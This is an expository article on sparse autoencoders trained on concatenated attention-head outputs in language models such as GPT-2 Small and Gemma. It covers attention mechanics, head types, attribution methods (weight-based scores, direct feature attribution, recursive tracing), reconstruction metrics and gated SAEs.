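# Sparse autoencoders trained on concatenated attention-head outputs

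## Attention heads, their outputs and sparse dictionaries

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a trained neural network's weights and internal activity to work out which algorithms it runs. In language models, much of this work concerns attention layers, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the joined outputs of a layer's attention heads is one tool for reading these layers. It rewrites the layer's activity at each point in a text as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, and researchers hope that each vector corresponds to something a person can name. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) set out the method in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* and applied it mostly to GPT-2 Small, a language model of about 100 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019.

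### Inside an attention layer

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as an embedding of the token, and every layer adds its output to it. Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which work on one token at a time, so only attention moves information between tokens. A matrix then turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

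The residual stream of GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, and each of the model's 12 attention layers runs 12 heads in parallel. From the residual stream vector $x_i$ at token $i$ (after a normalisation step), a head computes a query, a key and a value, each only 64 numbers long:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The score between token $i$ and an earlier token $j$ is the dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$, divided by the square root of 64. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. With three tokens to choose from and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Later tokens get no weight, since the model has to predict them. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

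$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The layer joins the 12 head outputs end to end into one vector, $z_{\text{cat}}$, which again has 12 × 64 = 768 entries. It multiplies this vector by the output projection $W_O$ and adds the result to the residual stream. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the joining is only a convenience of computation. Cut $W_O$ into one block per head, and the same result appears as a plain sum:

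$$W_O\, z_{\text{cat}} = \sum_h W_O^h z^h$$

Each head has its own 64 dimensions in $z_{\text{cat}}$. The projection $W_O$ sums the heads' contributions, so it is no longer possible to tell from the total what each head contributed. Kissane and colleagues therefore trained on $z_{\text{cat}}$. They expected to find the same dictionary entries before and after the projection because the map is linear. This is reasonable but not guaranteed, since $W_O$ can enlarge or shrink an error of a given size in $z_{\text{cat}}$.

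A head performs two separable computations. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ controls the attention weights, and the product $W_O W_V$ controls what an attended token contributes. Elhage and colleagues call these the query-key (QK) circuit and the output-value (OV) circuit. The softmax is entirely in the QK circuit, so if one records the attention weights from a run and holds them fixed, $z$ becomes a linear function of the values. This makes it possible to split a dictionary entry's activation exactly among heads and source tokens.

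This separation causes errors that Elhage and colleagues found in very small models. Suppose a head attends back to "keep" from both "in" and "at", which helps the model complete "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". The OV circuit receives no information from the attending token, so the same head must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". The separation also affects the study of $z_{\text{cat}}$, because the vector contains the outcome of both circuits but not the scores that produced the attention weights.

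### Head types known before the dictionaries

Researchers had already studied heads one at a time and named several recurring types. Each type has a rule for where to attend and an effect on the attending token.

| Head type | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | The token just before the current one | Copies that token's identity to the current position, for later layers to use |
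| Induction | The token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one | Raises the probability of that token |
| Duplicate-token | An earlier occurrence of the current token | Marks the current token as a repeat |
| Successor | An item from an ordered series, such as "Monday" | Raises the next item, "Tuesday" |
| Name-mover | A name earlier in the text | Raises the probability of that name |
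| Copy-suppression | An earlier instance of a token the model is about to predict | Lowers the probability of that token |

Previous-token and induction heads work as a pair. When a text contains A, then B, and later A again, a previous-token head in one layer copies the identity of A into B's position. In a later layer, an induction head at the second A matches the current token against these copies, attends to B, and makes B a more likely prediction. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer is not enough because B and the second A share no information until the previous-token head has copied A. Elhage and colleagues discovered the mechanism in two-layer models without MLPs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) then argued that it plays a major part in how large models learn from their prompts in general, well beyond literal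 repetition.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described name-mover heads while tracing how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", an example of the indirect object identification (IOI) task. They explained this behavior with 26 heads in seven classes. Duplicate-token heads, helped by induction heads, detect that John has appeared twice. Another group steers attention away from John, and the name-mover heads copy the remaining name.

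Wang and colleagues also found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero), that lowered the logit of the correct name, and speculated that these might help the model hedge. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that its main role is to suppress copying. Earlier layers often favour a token merely because it has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they favour a second "love". Head 10.7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers that token's logit, which makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this mechanism, 76.9% of its effect on the model's output distribution remained.

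### Why single heads are hard to read

Head 10.7 is a favourable case. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found heads that increment days, months and numbers in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They then tested the strongest one in Pythia-1.4B on 128 random passages of real text, looking for places where removing the head's direct effect made the next token harder to predict. Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's reduction in loss. The head also completed acronyms from the words they stand for, copied earlier tokens, and made numbers more likely if they were larger than a number already in the context. Another 28.7% of the reduction fitted none of these descriptions.

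Researchers call a component with several unrelated roles polysemantic. They first noticed the problem in individual neurons. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents concepts as slightly overlapping directions in activation space, which lets it represent more concepts than it has neurons.

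A neuron writes along a single direction, so when it has two meanings, later layers need other neurons to distinguish them. But an attention head writes into a space of many dimensions, so it can put unrelated results in different directions without relying on other heads. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *HeadVis* and conclude that a head can be polysemantic with or without superposition. In their example, an early head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku attends from the second part of a split year to the first (776 to 1, in 1776), from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from one line break to the previous one. Attention superposition is a separate hypothesis, that layers also spread one behaviour across several heads.

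Luger and colleagues give further reasons why heads are harder to inspect than neurons. A neuron has one activation per token, which a researcher can sort and browse. A head has an attention weight for every pair of tokens and combines two circuits, neither of which reduces to a single direction.

A label also does not carry over safely from one model to another. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) screened three models of roughly a billion active parameters for successor heads, using the attention pattern that Gould and colleagues reported. In OLMo 1B and OLMoE, the best candidates put at least 78% of their attention on the current token, as expected. In Pythia 1B, the top candidate put 91% on the previous token and 7% on the current one. A screen based on attention alone can select an ordinary previous-token head, so the Pythia result is at least as much evidence against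 the screen as it is evidence that Pythia has a different successor mechanism.

### The sparse autoencoder

If a layer's different jobs lie along different directions in $z_{\text{cat}}$, a method that finds directions can separate them without first deciding which head does what. Sparse autoencoders had done this for other parts of language models in 2023, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), and in work by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, who decomposed the MLP of a one-layer transformer. Kissane and colleagues kept the recipe of Bricken and colleagues and changed the vector it works on. Their SAE writes each $z_{\text{cat}}$ as

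$$z_{\text{cat}} = \sum_i f_i(z_{\text{cat}})\, d_i + b + \varepsilon(z_{\text{cat}})$$

Each index $i$ stands for one dictionary entry, or latent. (Many papers say "feature".) The decoder vector $d_i$ has length one and is the direction that the latent writes. The activation $f_i$ is zero or positive and measures how strongly the latent is present. A constant bias $b$ is the same for every token, and $\varepsilon$ is the error, meaning whatever the dictionary fails to rebuild. The encoder computes the activations with one vector $w_i$ per latent and a threshold:

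$$f_i(z_{\text{cat}}) = \text{ReLU}(w_i^\top z_{\text{cat}} + c_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is another learned bias, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts all these quantities to minimise a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert z_{\text{cat}} - \hat z_{\text{cat}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where $\hat z_{\text{cat}}$ is the reconstruction, the right-hand side of the first equation without its error term. The squared error rewards accuracy. The second term charges for the total activation and so pushes most latents to zero on any given token, while $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. The fixed length of the decoder vectors closes a loophole, because otherwise the SAE could escape the charge by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors to match. Nothing in the loss mentions meaning. That sparse latents tend to be intelligible is an empirical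 finding, and researchers have to check it for each dictionary. The same two-term loss still serves as the textbook definition in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), although variants of it have multiplied.

The dictionaries are much wider than the vectors they reconstruct. For most layers of GPT-2 Small, Kissane and colleagues used 24,576 latents, 32 for every dimension of $z_{\text{cat}}$, and they used twice as many in layers 5 and 7. They trained on the model's activations on web text, shuffled to spread neighbouring tokens across batches. Some latents permanently stop firing early in training, so they periodically reinitialised the weights of the latents that fired least often. One GPU could train the SAE for one layer overnight.

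Two numbers describe the result. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, and lower means sparser. Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction takes the place of the real $z_{\text{cat}}$:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the untouched model's prediction loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the layer's output, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when zeros replace it. If a model has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 3.5 with zeros and to 3.1 with the reconstruction, the SAE has recovered 80% of the loss. Kissane and colleagues generally aimed for about 80% with an L0 of around 20.

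### From a two-layer model to GPT-2 Small

The method first appeared in January 2024, in a post by Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research. The post covered the second attention layer of a two-layer language model. The same four soon trained an SAE for every attention layer of GPT-2 Small, with little change to the procedure (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024, *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*). Some of the new latents matched known duplicate-token, successor, name-mover and copy-suppression heads. This was encouraging, though the researchers admitted that knowing these types beforehand made them easier to spot.

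On 6 March 2024 Krzyzanowski, as robertzk, posted *We Inspected Every Head In GPT-2 Small using SAEs*, which surveys all 144 heads by examining the latents most closely tied to each. The paper followed in June, with Joseph Bloom as a fifth author. Bloom had trained an SAE on one layer of Gemma-2B, a Google model about twenty times the size of GPT-2 Small. Kissane and colleagues presented the work at a workshop of ICML 2024, a machine learning conference. Conmy (2024) collected the posts, along with a fourth post on circuit analysis, under the title *Attention Output SAEs*.

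Luger and colleagues group attention-output SAEs with two later alternatives, multi-token transcoders and low-rank sparse attention, the method of *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025). In all three, each latent writes along one fixed direction, and they differ mainly in how they treat attention patterns. SAEs start from what the original heads have already gathered, multi-token transcoders reuse the original patterns frozen, and low-rank sparse attention learns new ones.

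## Tracing a latent to heads and source tokens

Once an SAE has reduced a layer's activity at some token to twenty or so active latents, a researcher will want to know which heads produced each latent and which earlier tokens those heads read. Algebra alone gives much of the answer, without further training or experiments on the model. This is possible because Kissane and colleagues chose to train one SAE on all of a layer's heads and to place it before the output projection.

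### One dictionary for all the heads

A dictionary trained on a single head of GPT-2 Small receives only that head's 64-dimensional output. If a layer represents "this sentence is a question" partly in one head's output and partly in another's, separate dictionaries for the two heads would each contain a fragment, and nothing in either would connect them. In a joint dictionary, one decoder vector can have large entries in both heads' portions of $z_{\text{cat}}$. Kissane and colleagues concatenated the outputs so that the method could handle features that are linear combinations of several heads' outputs. A joint dictionary can in principle still represent behaviours that stay within one head, because a decoder vector can be close to zero in the other heads' portions.

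A more general reason not to rely on the boundaries between heads is that different sets of heads can produce the same layer output. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that replacing any head with two heads that share its QK circuit and divide its OV circuit between them, say 30% and 70%, leaves the layer's output unchanged. Per-head dictionaries would then learn the original head's latents twice, while a joint dictionary could still represent each one with a single decoder vector that covers both heads.

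Some researchers still train on each head separately. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, used the same training setup on GPT-2 Small but trained a separate SAE on every head. They wanted explicit rules for when a latent fires, such as "If" followed later by "then", and rules are easier to extract when each latent depends on only one attention pattern, whereas a latent in a joint dictionary may depend on twelve. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) passes each head's output through an autoencoder and keeps only the index of the most active latent. This single code per head may be enough to identify which heads take part in a task, but it cannot represent a result that two heads produce together.

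*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) later applied the joint design to larger models, releasing SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Its attention SAEs were trained on the concatenated outputs of all heads in a layer, before the projection, as in Kissane and colleagues' work.

### Before the projection

The projection merges the slices of a latent just as it merges the heads' outputs. Write $d_i^h$ for the part of latent $i$'s decoder vector that lies in head $h$'s portion of $z_{\text{cat}}$. Then

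$$W_O\, d_i = \sum_h W_O^h\, d_i^h$$

An SAE trained after the projection would learn only the total on the left. In GPT-2 Small, $z_{\text{cat}}$ and the residual stream have the same length, so if $W_O$ is invertible, one could map this direction back and split it by head. But the inverse magnifies errors in every direction that $W_O$ shrinks, and no inverse exists in a model where $z_{\text{cat}}$ is longer than the residual stream. Training on $z_{\text{cat}}$ makes this step unnecessary because every decoder vector is already divided by head.

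Another reason to prefer the earlier site is that Gemma 2's attention layers apply RMSNorm after the projection. RMSNorm divides a vector by its overall size, so the layer's final output is not a linear function of $z_{\text{cat}}$, and the contributions from separate heads no longer simply add. Lieberum and colleagues put their attention SAEs before both the projection and RMSNorm, but their MLP SAEs after the corresponding normalisation.

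### Attribution from the weights

The simplest way to connect a latent with heads is to compare the lengths of its decoder slices. Weight-based head attribution, as Kissane and colleagues define it, gives latent $i$ a score for each head $h$:

$$s_i^h = \frac{\lVert d_i^h \rVert_2}{\sum_k \lVert d_i^k \rVert_2}$$

Each latent's scores sum to one across the heads. They depend only on the SAE's weights, so for a layer with 24,576 latents and 12 heads, one can compute all 295,000 or so scores without running the language model on any text. One can then find the top head for a given latent, or rank all the layer's latents by their score for a given head. Ranking latents by head made it practical to survey all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small.

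The formula divides by a sum of lengths, not of squared lengths, so the scores look more evenly spread than shares of squared length would. Suppose a decoder vector of length one has a slice of length 0.9 in one head. That head holds 81% of the squared length. If the other eleven heads share the rest equally, each has a slice of length 0.13, and together these add 1.45 to the denominator. The dominant head therefore scores only 0.38. Although this is below half, it is a high score, because a latent spread equally over all twelve heads would give each of them 0.08.

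### Attribution on one token

The decoder describes what a latent writes into the reconstruction. Whether the latent fires on a particular token depends on its encoder vector $w_i$, and the same cut into slices works there. It turns the activation before the threshold into a sum with one dot product per head:

$$f_i^{\text{pre}} = c_i + \sum_h (w_i^h)^\top z^h$$

Each term in the sum is one head's contribution. Kissane and colleagues call this direct feature attribution (DFA) by head, after direct logit attribution, an older technique that splits an output token's score among a model's components in the same way. DFA by head holds fixed only the head outputs recorded on that token. A contribution can be negative, meaning that the head lowers the sum, so it is safer to read contributions as amounts than as percentages. The bias $c_i$ is not attributed to any head.

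To find each head's contribution to a latent, the researchers always use the latent's pre-ReLU value, which is a linear function of $z$ and equals the activation whenever the latent is active. They edited their text to make this clear after a reader objected, when the method first appeared, that the ReLU makes the activation nonlinear and that it was therefore unclear whether each head's contribution could be found.

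A latent's pre-ReLU value splits exactly into head contributions and a bias, but a head's contribution does not always predict how much the activation would change without that head's output. For example, if two heads contribute 0.2 and 1.6 and the bias is −0.5, the activation is 1.3. Setting the first head's output to zero would lower the activation by 0.2, which matches its contribution. Setting only the second head's output to zero would make the pre-ReLU value −0.3, which the ReLU would set to zero, so the activation would fall by 1.3 instead of 1.6. Inactive latents have no activation to divide among the heads, but the split still shows which heads raised or lowered the pre-ReLU value.

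The argument also holds for newer SAEs with different thresholds. Lieberum and colleagues use JumpReLU, which sets values below a learned positive threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged, so an active latent's activation still equals its pre-threshold value. TopK SAEs keep only a fixed number of the largest activations on each token. DFA can split the value of a latent that is kept, but whether it is kept also depends on the values of the other latents.

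### When the two measures disagree

A small example with invented numbers shows how far apart the measures can be. Suppose a layer has two heads with two-dimensional outputs, and one latent has decoder slices (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2), encoder slices (1, 0) and (1, 1), and a bias of zero. On some token, the heads output (0.2, 0.5) and (1.0, 0.6). $W_O$ preserves the length of any vector in the first head's slice and stretches any vector in the second head's slice fourfold.

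| | First head | Second head |
|---|---|---|
| Length of decoder slice | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Weight-based score | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| DFA on this token | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Length of decoder slice after $W_O$ | 0.89 | 1.79 |

The second head is responsible for nearly all of this latent's activation on this token, although by weight the latent belongs mostly to the first head. The first head's output contributes 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the activation, and the second head's contributes 1 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.6. Because of the stretch in $W_O$, the second head also accounts for the longer of the two vectors that the latent adds to the residual stream.

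These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. The weight-based score measures how much of the latent's decoder vector lies in each head's portion of $z_{\text{cat}}$, and it is the same on every token where the latent fires. DFA measures how much each head's output contributed to the latent firing on this particular token. The length after $W_O$ is the size of each head's slice of the latent in the residual stream, where later layers read it, although two long slices can point in opposite directions and partly cancel. Kissane and colleagues introduced the weight-based score as a proxy for how strongly each head writes a feature, but it ignores what the heads output on real text and what $W_O$ does to those outputs.

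It also depends on a convention for scaling each head's values. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that multiplying a head's value weights and value bias by any positive number, and dividing its block of $W_O$ by the same number, leaves the head's contribution to the residual stream unchanged. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) states the general rule that any invertible change of basis among the values makes no difference as long as $W_O$ undoes it, so the attention output determines only the product of the value and output matrices. The lengths of vectors in $z_{\text{cat}}$ can therefore change without changing what the model computes.

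If we multiply the second head's values by four in the example and divide its block of $W_O$ by four, the model behaves exactly as before, but the second head's outputs in $z_{\text{cat}}$ are four times as long. Rewriting the latent in the new coordinates and rescaling its decoder vector to length one gives slices of (0.4, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.4), so the two heads' weight-based scores are swapped. The ratio of the two DFA contributions is still one to eight, and the ratio of the lengths after $W_O$ is still one to two. A new SAE trained on the rescaled model might not learn the same latent, because the squared error would weight mistakes in the second head's output sixteen times as heavily as before. Comparing the lengths of $W_O^h d_i^h$ instead of $d_i^h$ removes this dependence from the score, but not the effect on training. How unevenly the blocks of $W_O$ stretch their inputs in a real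 model would have to be measured.

In practice the two measures agree more often than the example suggests. At an activation of 1.8, the latent would rebuild the first head's output as (1.44, 0.72), when the real output was (0.2, 0.5). Other latents, the constant bias or the error term would have to make up the difference. If this happened on most tokens where the latent fired, the reconstruction loss would penalise the mismatch, and training would tend to shrink the latent's first slice. Large disagreements are therefore more plausible on single tokens than on average.

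The researchers compared the weight-based scores with DFA on a random selection of heads in GPT-2 Small. For each head and latent, they summed the squares of the head's DFA contributions over many tokens and divided by the same sum for all heads. The resulting shares correlated with the weight-based scores and ranked latents in roughly the same order, though the top of the ranking matched less well for a few heads, such as 8.5. The researchers had used the weights for their survey because DFA over a large dataset takes much more compute, but they recommended the DFA-based measure to anyone who repeats the work. In the earlier two-layer model, they had found one anomaly, a latent for questions beginning with "Which". DFA showed an important contribution from a head that hardly appeared in the latent's decoder weights, and they could not fully explain why.

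### Attribution to source tokens

Since each head's output is a weighted sum of values, the activation splits once more, by source token. With $t$ for the current token and $s$ for an earlier token (or $t$ itself), it becomes

$$f_i^{\text{pre}} = c_i + \sum_h \sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}^h\, (w_i^h)^\top v_s^h$$

The result is a grid with one entry for every pair of head and source token. Summing over heads gives DFA by source token. The entries still sum exactly to the pre-ReLU activation minus its bias if the attention weights $A_{ts}^h$ are held fixed at the values recorded in that run. The grid therefore shows how much each head contributed to the latent from each token, but doesn't explain why the head attended to that token.

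DFA by source token resembles an attention pattern and is often more informative. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a head gives 70% of its attention to the first token and 20% to the word "board". The first token's value has a dot product of 0.1 with the encoder slice, so it contributes 0.07. The value for "board" has a dot product of 3, so it contributes 0.6. The first token gets the most attention but contributes little to this latent, although it could contribute a great deal to another latent that reads from the same head.

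With one dictionary per head the sum over heads drops out, and this is the form that Friedman and colleagues use. One of their latents, in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, fires on "then" in sentences such as "If that's his attitude, then", and its DFA falls on "If". They then go a step further and replace the residual stream at the source token with the latents of another SAE, trained on the layer's input. Each input latent $j$ contributes a product of three numbers:

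$$A_{ts} \times f_j(x_s) \times \big(w_i^\top W_V\, d_j\big)$$

Here $f_j(x_s)$ is the activation of the input latent at the source token, and $d_j$ is its decoder vector. The attention weight and the activation change with the text. The term in brackets, called the value score, depends only on the weights, so it only has to be calculated once. For the "then" latent, an input latent that responds to "If" has the highest value score among the listed pairs, 0.139, and one that responds to "Both" has 0.108. Value scores show which input latents would activate the output latent if the head attended to their tokens, even in text that hasn't been run through the model.

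Luger and colleagues built a similar calculation into their tool for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their OV attribution expresses a head's output as a sum over pairs of latents, one at the attended token and one in the output. In a poem where a head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", the top pair consists of "the current token is a line break" and "say a line break". The head copies the line break forward, as an ordinary induction head would copy a word.

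### Following a latent back through earlier layers

A source token's residual stream already contains the work of earlier layers, including information that earlier attention layers fetched from other tokens. Recursive direct feature attribution follows this chain backwards. Kissane and colleagues combined their attention-output SAEs with residual-stream SAEs that Joseph Bloom had trained for GPT-2 Small, and built an online tool that runs the procedure on any prompt:

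1. Choose an active attention latent at token $t$ and use DFA to find the source tokens that contributed most.
2. At one of these tokens, $s$, split the contribution among the latents of the residual-stream SAE.
3. Choose one residual latent and split its own pre-threshold activation among the token embedding, the position embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.
4. Where an earlier attention layer contributed, split its output into the latents of that layer's attention-output SAE.
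5. Choose one of those latents, treat $s$ as the current token, and start again.

The procedure has to hold the LayerNorm standard deviation fixed as well as the attention patterns. Before computing its values, an attention layer applies LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the residual stream vector and divides by its standard deviation. The division makes this step nonlinear, because the standard deviation depends on the whole vector, so changing one component rescales all the others. Treating the standard deviation recorded from the run as a constant makes the values a linear function of the residual stream, so step 2 is again an exact sum. That sum includes a term for the error of the residual-stream SAE, which no latent accounts for.

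In one published example, the prompt is "Amanda Heyman, professional photographer. She". A layer 3 latent that responds to female pronouns is active on "She", and DFA by source token traces this activation to "anda", the second half of "Amanda". The residual latents that contribute there include one for names ending in "anda" and one specific to "Amanda". An attention pattern would show only that the head attended to "anda". The token carries several pieces of information by that point in the network, and splitting its contribution by residual latent shows which of them contributed to the pronoun latent.

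The researchers traced a longer chain in the prompt "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", which GPT-2 Small tends to continue with a pronoun that fits Dave. At the last token, a layer 10 latent for words like "he" and "his" receives 0.52 from "is", 0.31 from "friend" and only 0.11 from "Dave". Tracing back from "is", they picked a residual latent that fires on tokens following names. Part of its activation came from layer 2 attention, where they found a latent that fires just after the name Dave. So the model appears to move information about Dave first to "is" and then to the last token.

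The chain is plausible, but it covers a small part of the activation. The largest entry at "is" was the SAE's error, which supplied 0.13, a quarter of what "is" contributed. The residual latent that leads to Dave supplied 0.06. The layer 2 attention output contributed less to that latent (2.61) than the layer 5 MLP did (3.14). These figures are larger because each latent's activation is split separately, in that latent's own units. Because a researcher chooses one branch at each step and dozens are available, a path that makes sense is easier to find than one that explains most of the result. The Dave path is best treated as a hypothesis to test with an intervention.

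The recursion also has to stop at the 3.14 from layer 5. An MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each result, and multiplies by another matrix. In GPT-2 the function is GELU, which curves gradually, so there is no range in which a neuron's output equals its input. By contrast, the ReLU in an SAE leaves a latent's value unchanged above its threshold. Attention patterns and LayerNorm scales can also be handled, because they are multipliers that one can record and reuse while the vectors they act on still add up. Kissane and colleagues had no equivalent method for MLPs, so their tool follows only attention layers.

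Replacing an MLP with a transcoder lets attribution continue to earlier layers. A transcoder is a wide, sparse network that learns to produce an MLP's output from its input, and each of its active latents is a linear function of that input, just as an active SAE latent is a linear function of $z_{\text{cat}}$. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) develops the method and extends it through attention heads by carrying a latent's encoder vector backwards through a head's OV circuit and taking its dot product with an earlier component's output. Soon afterwards, Lieberum and colleagues included transcoders for the MLPs of Gemma 2 2B in their release, which made it possible to try the method on a larger model. Because a transcoder only approximates the MLP it replaces, the sums are exact for the model with transcoders but not for the original model. The extension through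 heads also covers only the OV circuit, so it misses any effect that earlier components have on the attention weights through the QK circuit.

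## How faithfully the dictionaries reconstruct attention outputs

A dictionary can reconstruct a layer poorly even when attribution is exact for every latent, so researchers also measure how much of the layer's output the latents account for. Kissane and colleagues did this for 14 attention layers in three models, and later teams trained the same kind of dictionary on models of up to 27 billion parameters.

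### The 2024 recipe and its results

Kissane and colleagues trained each SAE on between hundreds of millions and billions of $z_{\text{cat}}$ vectors. For GPT-2 Small, these came from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. For the two-layer model they used a mix of 80% web text and 20% code, and for Gemma-2B they used FineWeb, a newer web collection. All sequences were 128 tokens long, so no head could attend further back than that in the training data. The SAEs for the two-layer model and Gemma-2B had 16,384 latents, and those for GPT-2 Small had 24,576 or 49,152.

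The researchers had to periodically reset rarely firing latents, which is called resampling, because a latent that stays at zero on every input gets no gradient. After each reset, they cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value and raised it back over 1,000 steps. They did not resample for Gemma-2B, but used a revised loss that Anthropic researchers had published in April 2024 and a learning rate of 0.00005 instead of about 0.001.

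The results for GPT-2 Small were as follows:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 3 | 20 | 16 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 19 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 16 | 8 |
| Loss recovered (%) | 99 | 78 | 90 | 84 | 88 | 85 | 82 | 83 | 76 | 83 | 85 | 89 |

The SAE for the second layer of the two-layer model recovered 87% with an L0 of 12. The SAE for layer 6 of Gemma-2B had the weakest result, recovering 75% with an L0 of 90.

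The Gemma-2B result is not enough to show that the method works worse on attention layers in larger models. It covers a single layer, and the dictionary used a different recipe and had only 8 latents for every dimension of $z_{\text{cat}}$, against 32 or 64 in GPT-2 Small. Kissane and colleagues thought that their SAEs were probably far from the best available trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, because they had little compute, and that larger models might need more active latents. The table also shows little benefit from width, since the double-width dictionaries in layers 5 and 7 scored about the same as their neighbours, though a fair test would compare two widths on the same layer.

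### What loss recovered measures

Replacing $z_{\text{cat}}$ with zeros removes both the information that varies from token to token and the average vector, which is the same everywhere and which later layers adapted to during training. An SAE can therefore score well above 0% just by outputting a constant. In the earlier example, the SAE raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.1 and recovers 80% relative to zeros. If replacing $z_{\text{cat}}$ with the average vector gives a loss of 3.2, the same SAE recovers only 50% relative to that baseline.

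Kissane and colleagues acknowledged that zeros may be too harsh a baseline and mentioned two alternatives, the average output (mean ablation) and the output from some other text (resample ablation). They kept zeros to match Bricken and colleagues, whose MLP dictionary had recovered 79%.

The problem is most extreme at layer 27 of Gemma-7B. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs at several sites in this model, including $z_{\text{cat}}$ in four layers. At layer 27, two of their SAEs had an L0 that rounds to zero and still recovered more than 120% of the loss. An SAE with no active latents outputs only its bias, so a fixed vector did better than the layer's real output. The researchers traced this to a difference between their text and Gemma's training data. On their text, the model predicted better when they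 replaced this layer's output with its mean.

The percentage also cannot be compared across sites. Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the raw losses, which make this easy to see. Both SAEs below come from layer 13 of Gemma-7B, where the untouched model's loss is 2.5426:

| | $z_{\text{cat}}$ | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 13.2 | 13.1 |
| Loss with zeros | 2.5566 | 30.3588 |
| Loss with the SAE | 2.5459 | 2.7514 |
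| Loss recovered | 76.6% | 99.3% |
| Increase in loss from the SAE | 0.0033 | 0.2088 |

The residual-stream SAE recovers a higher percentage of the loss, even though it increases the model's loss about 63 times as much. The percentage is measured relative to zeroing the activations. Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the model has computed so far, while zeroing one attention layer in the middle of the network has little effect because every other layer still works.

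A small denominator also makes the score noisy. Another SAE on the same layer's $z_{\text{cat}}$ had an L0 of 28.1 and recovered only 63.8%, which is 13 points worse despite twice as many active latents, but the difference in loss is 0.0018. Kissane and colleagues recommended recording the raw losses with and without the SAE, but published only percentages for GPT-2 Small. The 99% in layer 0 could therefore mean that three latents rebuild the layer almost perfectly, or that zeroing the layer raises the loss so much that 1% of the increase is still large. An average over web text can also hide poor reconstruction on a particular task, such as indirect object identification.

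### Gated SAEs on Gemma-7B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues focused mainly on a flaw in the standard training loss. The penalty on total activation pushes the SAE to underestimate activations, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose a single latent must reconstruct a vector of length 1 that lies exactly along its decoder vector, and $\lambda$ is 1. The loss is $(1-f)^2 + f$, which is lowest at $f = 0.5$. The SAE therefore reconstructs only half the vector, although $f = 1$ would reconstruct all of it.

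Their gated SAE separates the decision whether a latent is active from the estimate of how active it is. With $\bar z$ for $z_{\text{cat}}$ minus the SAE's constant bias, the activation is

$$f_i = \mathbb{1}\big[w_i^\top \bar z + g_i > 0\big] \cdot \text{ReLU}\big(e^{r_i}\, w_i^\top \bar z + c_i\big)$$

The first factor is the gate, which is either 0 or 1. Both factors share the direction $w_i$ and differ only in the scale $e^{r_i}$ and the biases $g_i$ and $c_i$, so the design adds few parameters. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate. Since a step from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, the researchers penalize the positive part of the expression inside the brackets. They also add a third loss term, which penalizes the error when those same values are used for reconstruction through a frozen copy of the decoder.

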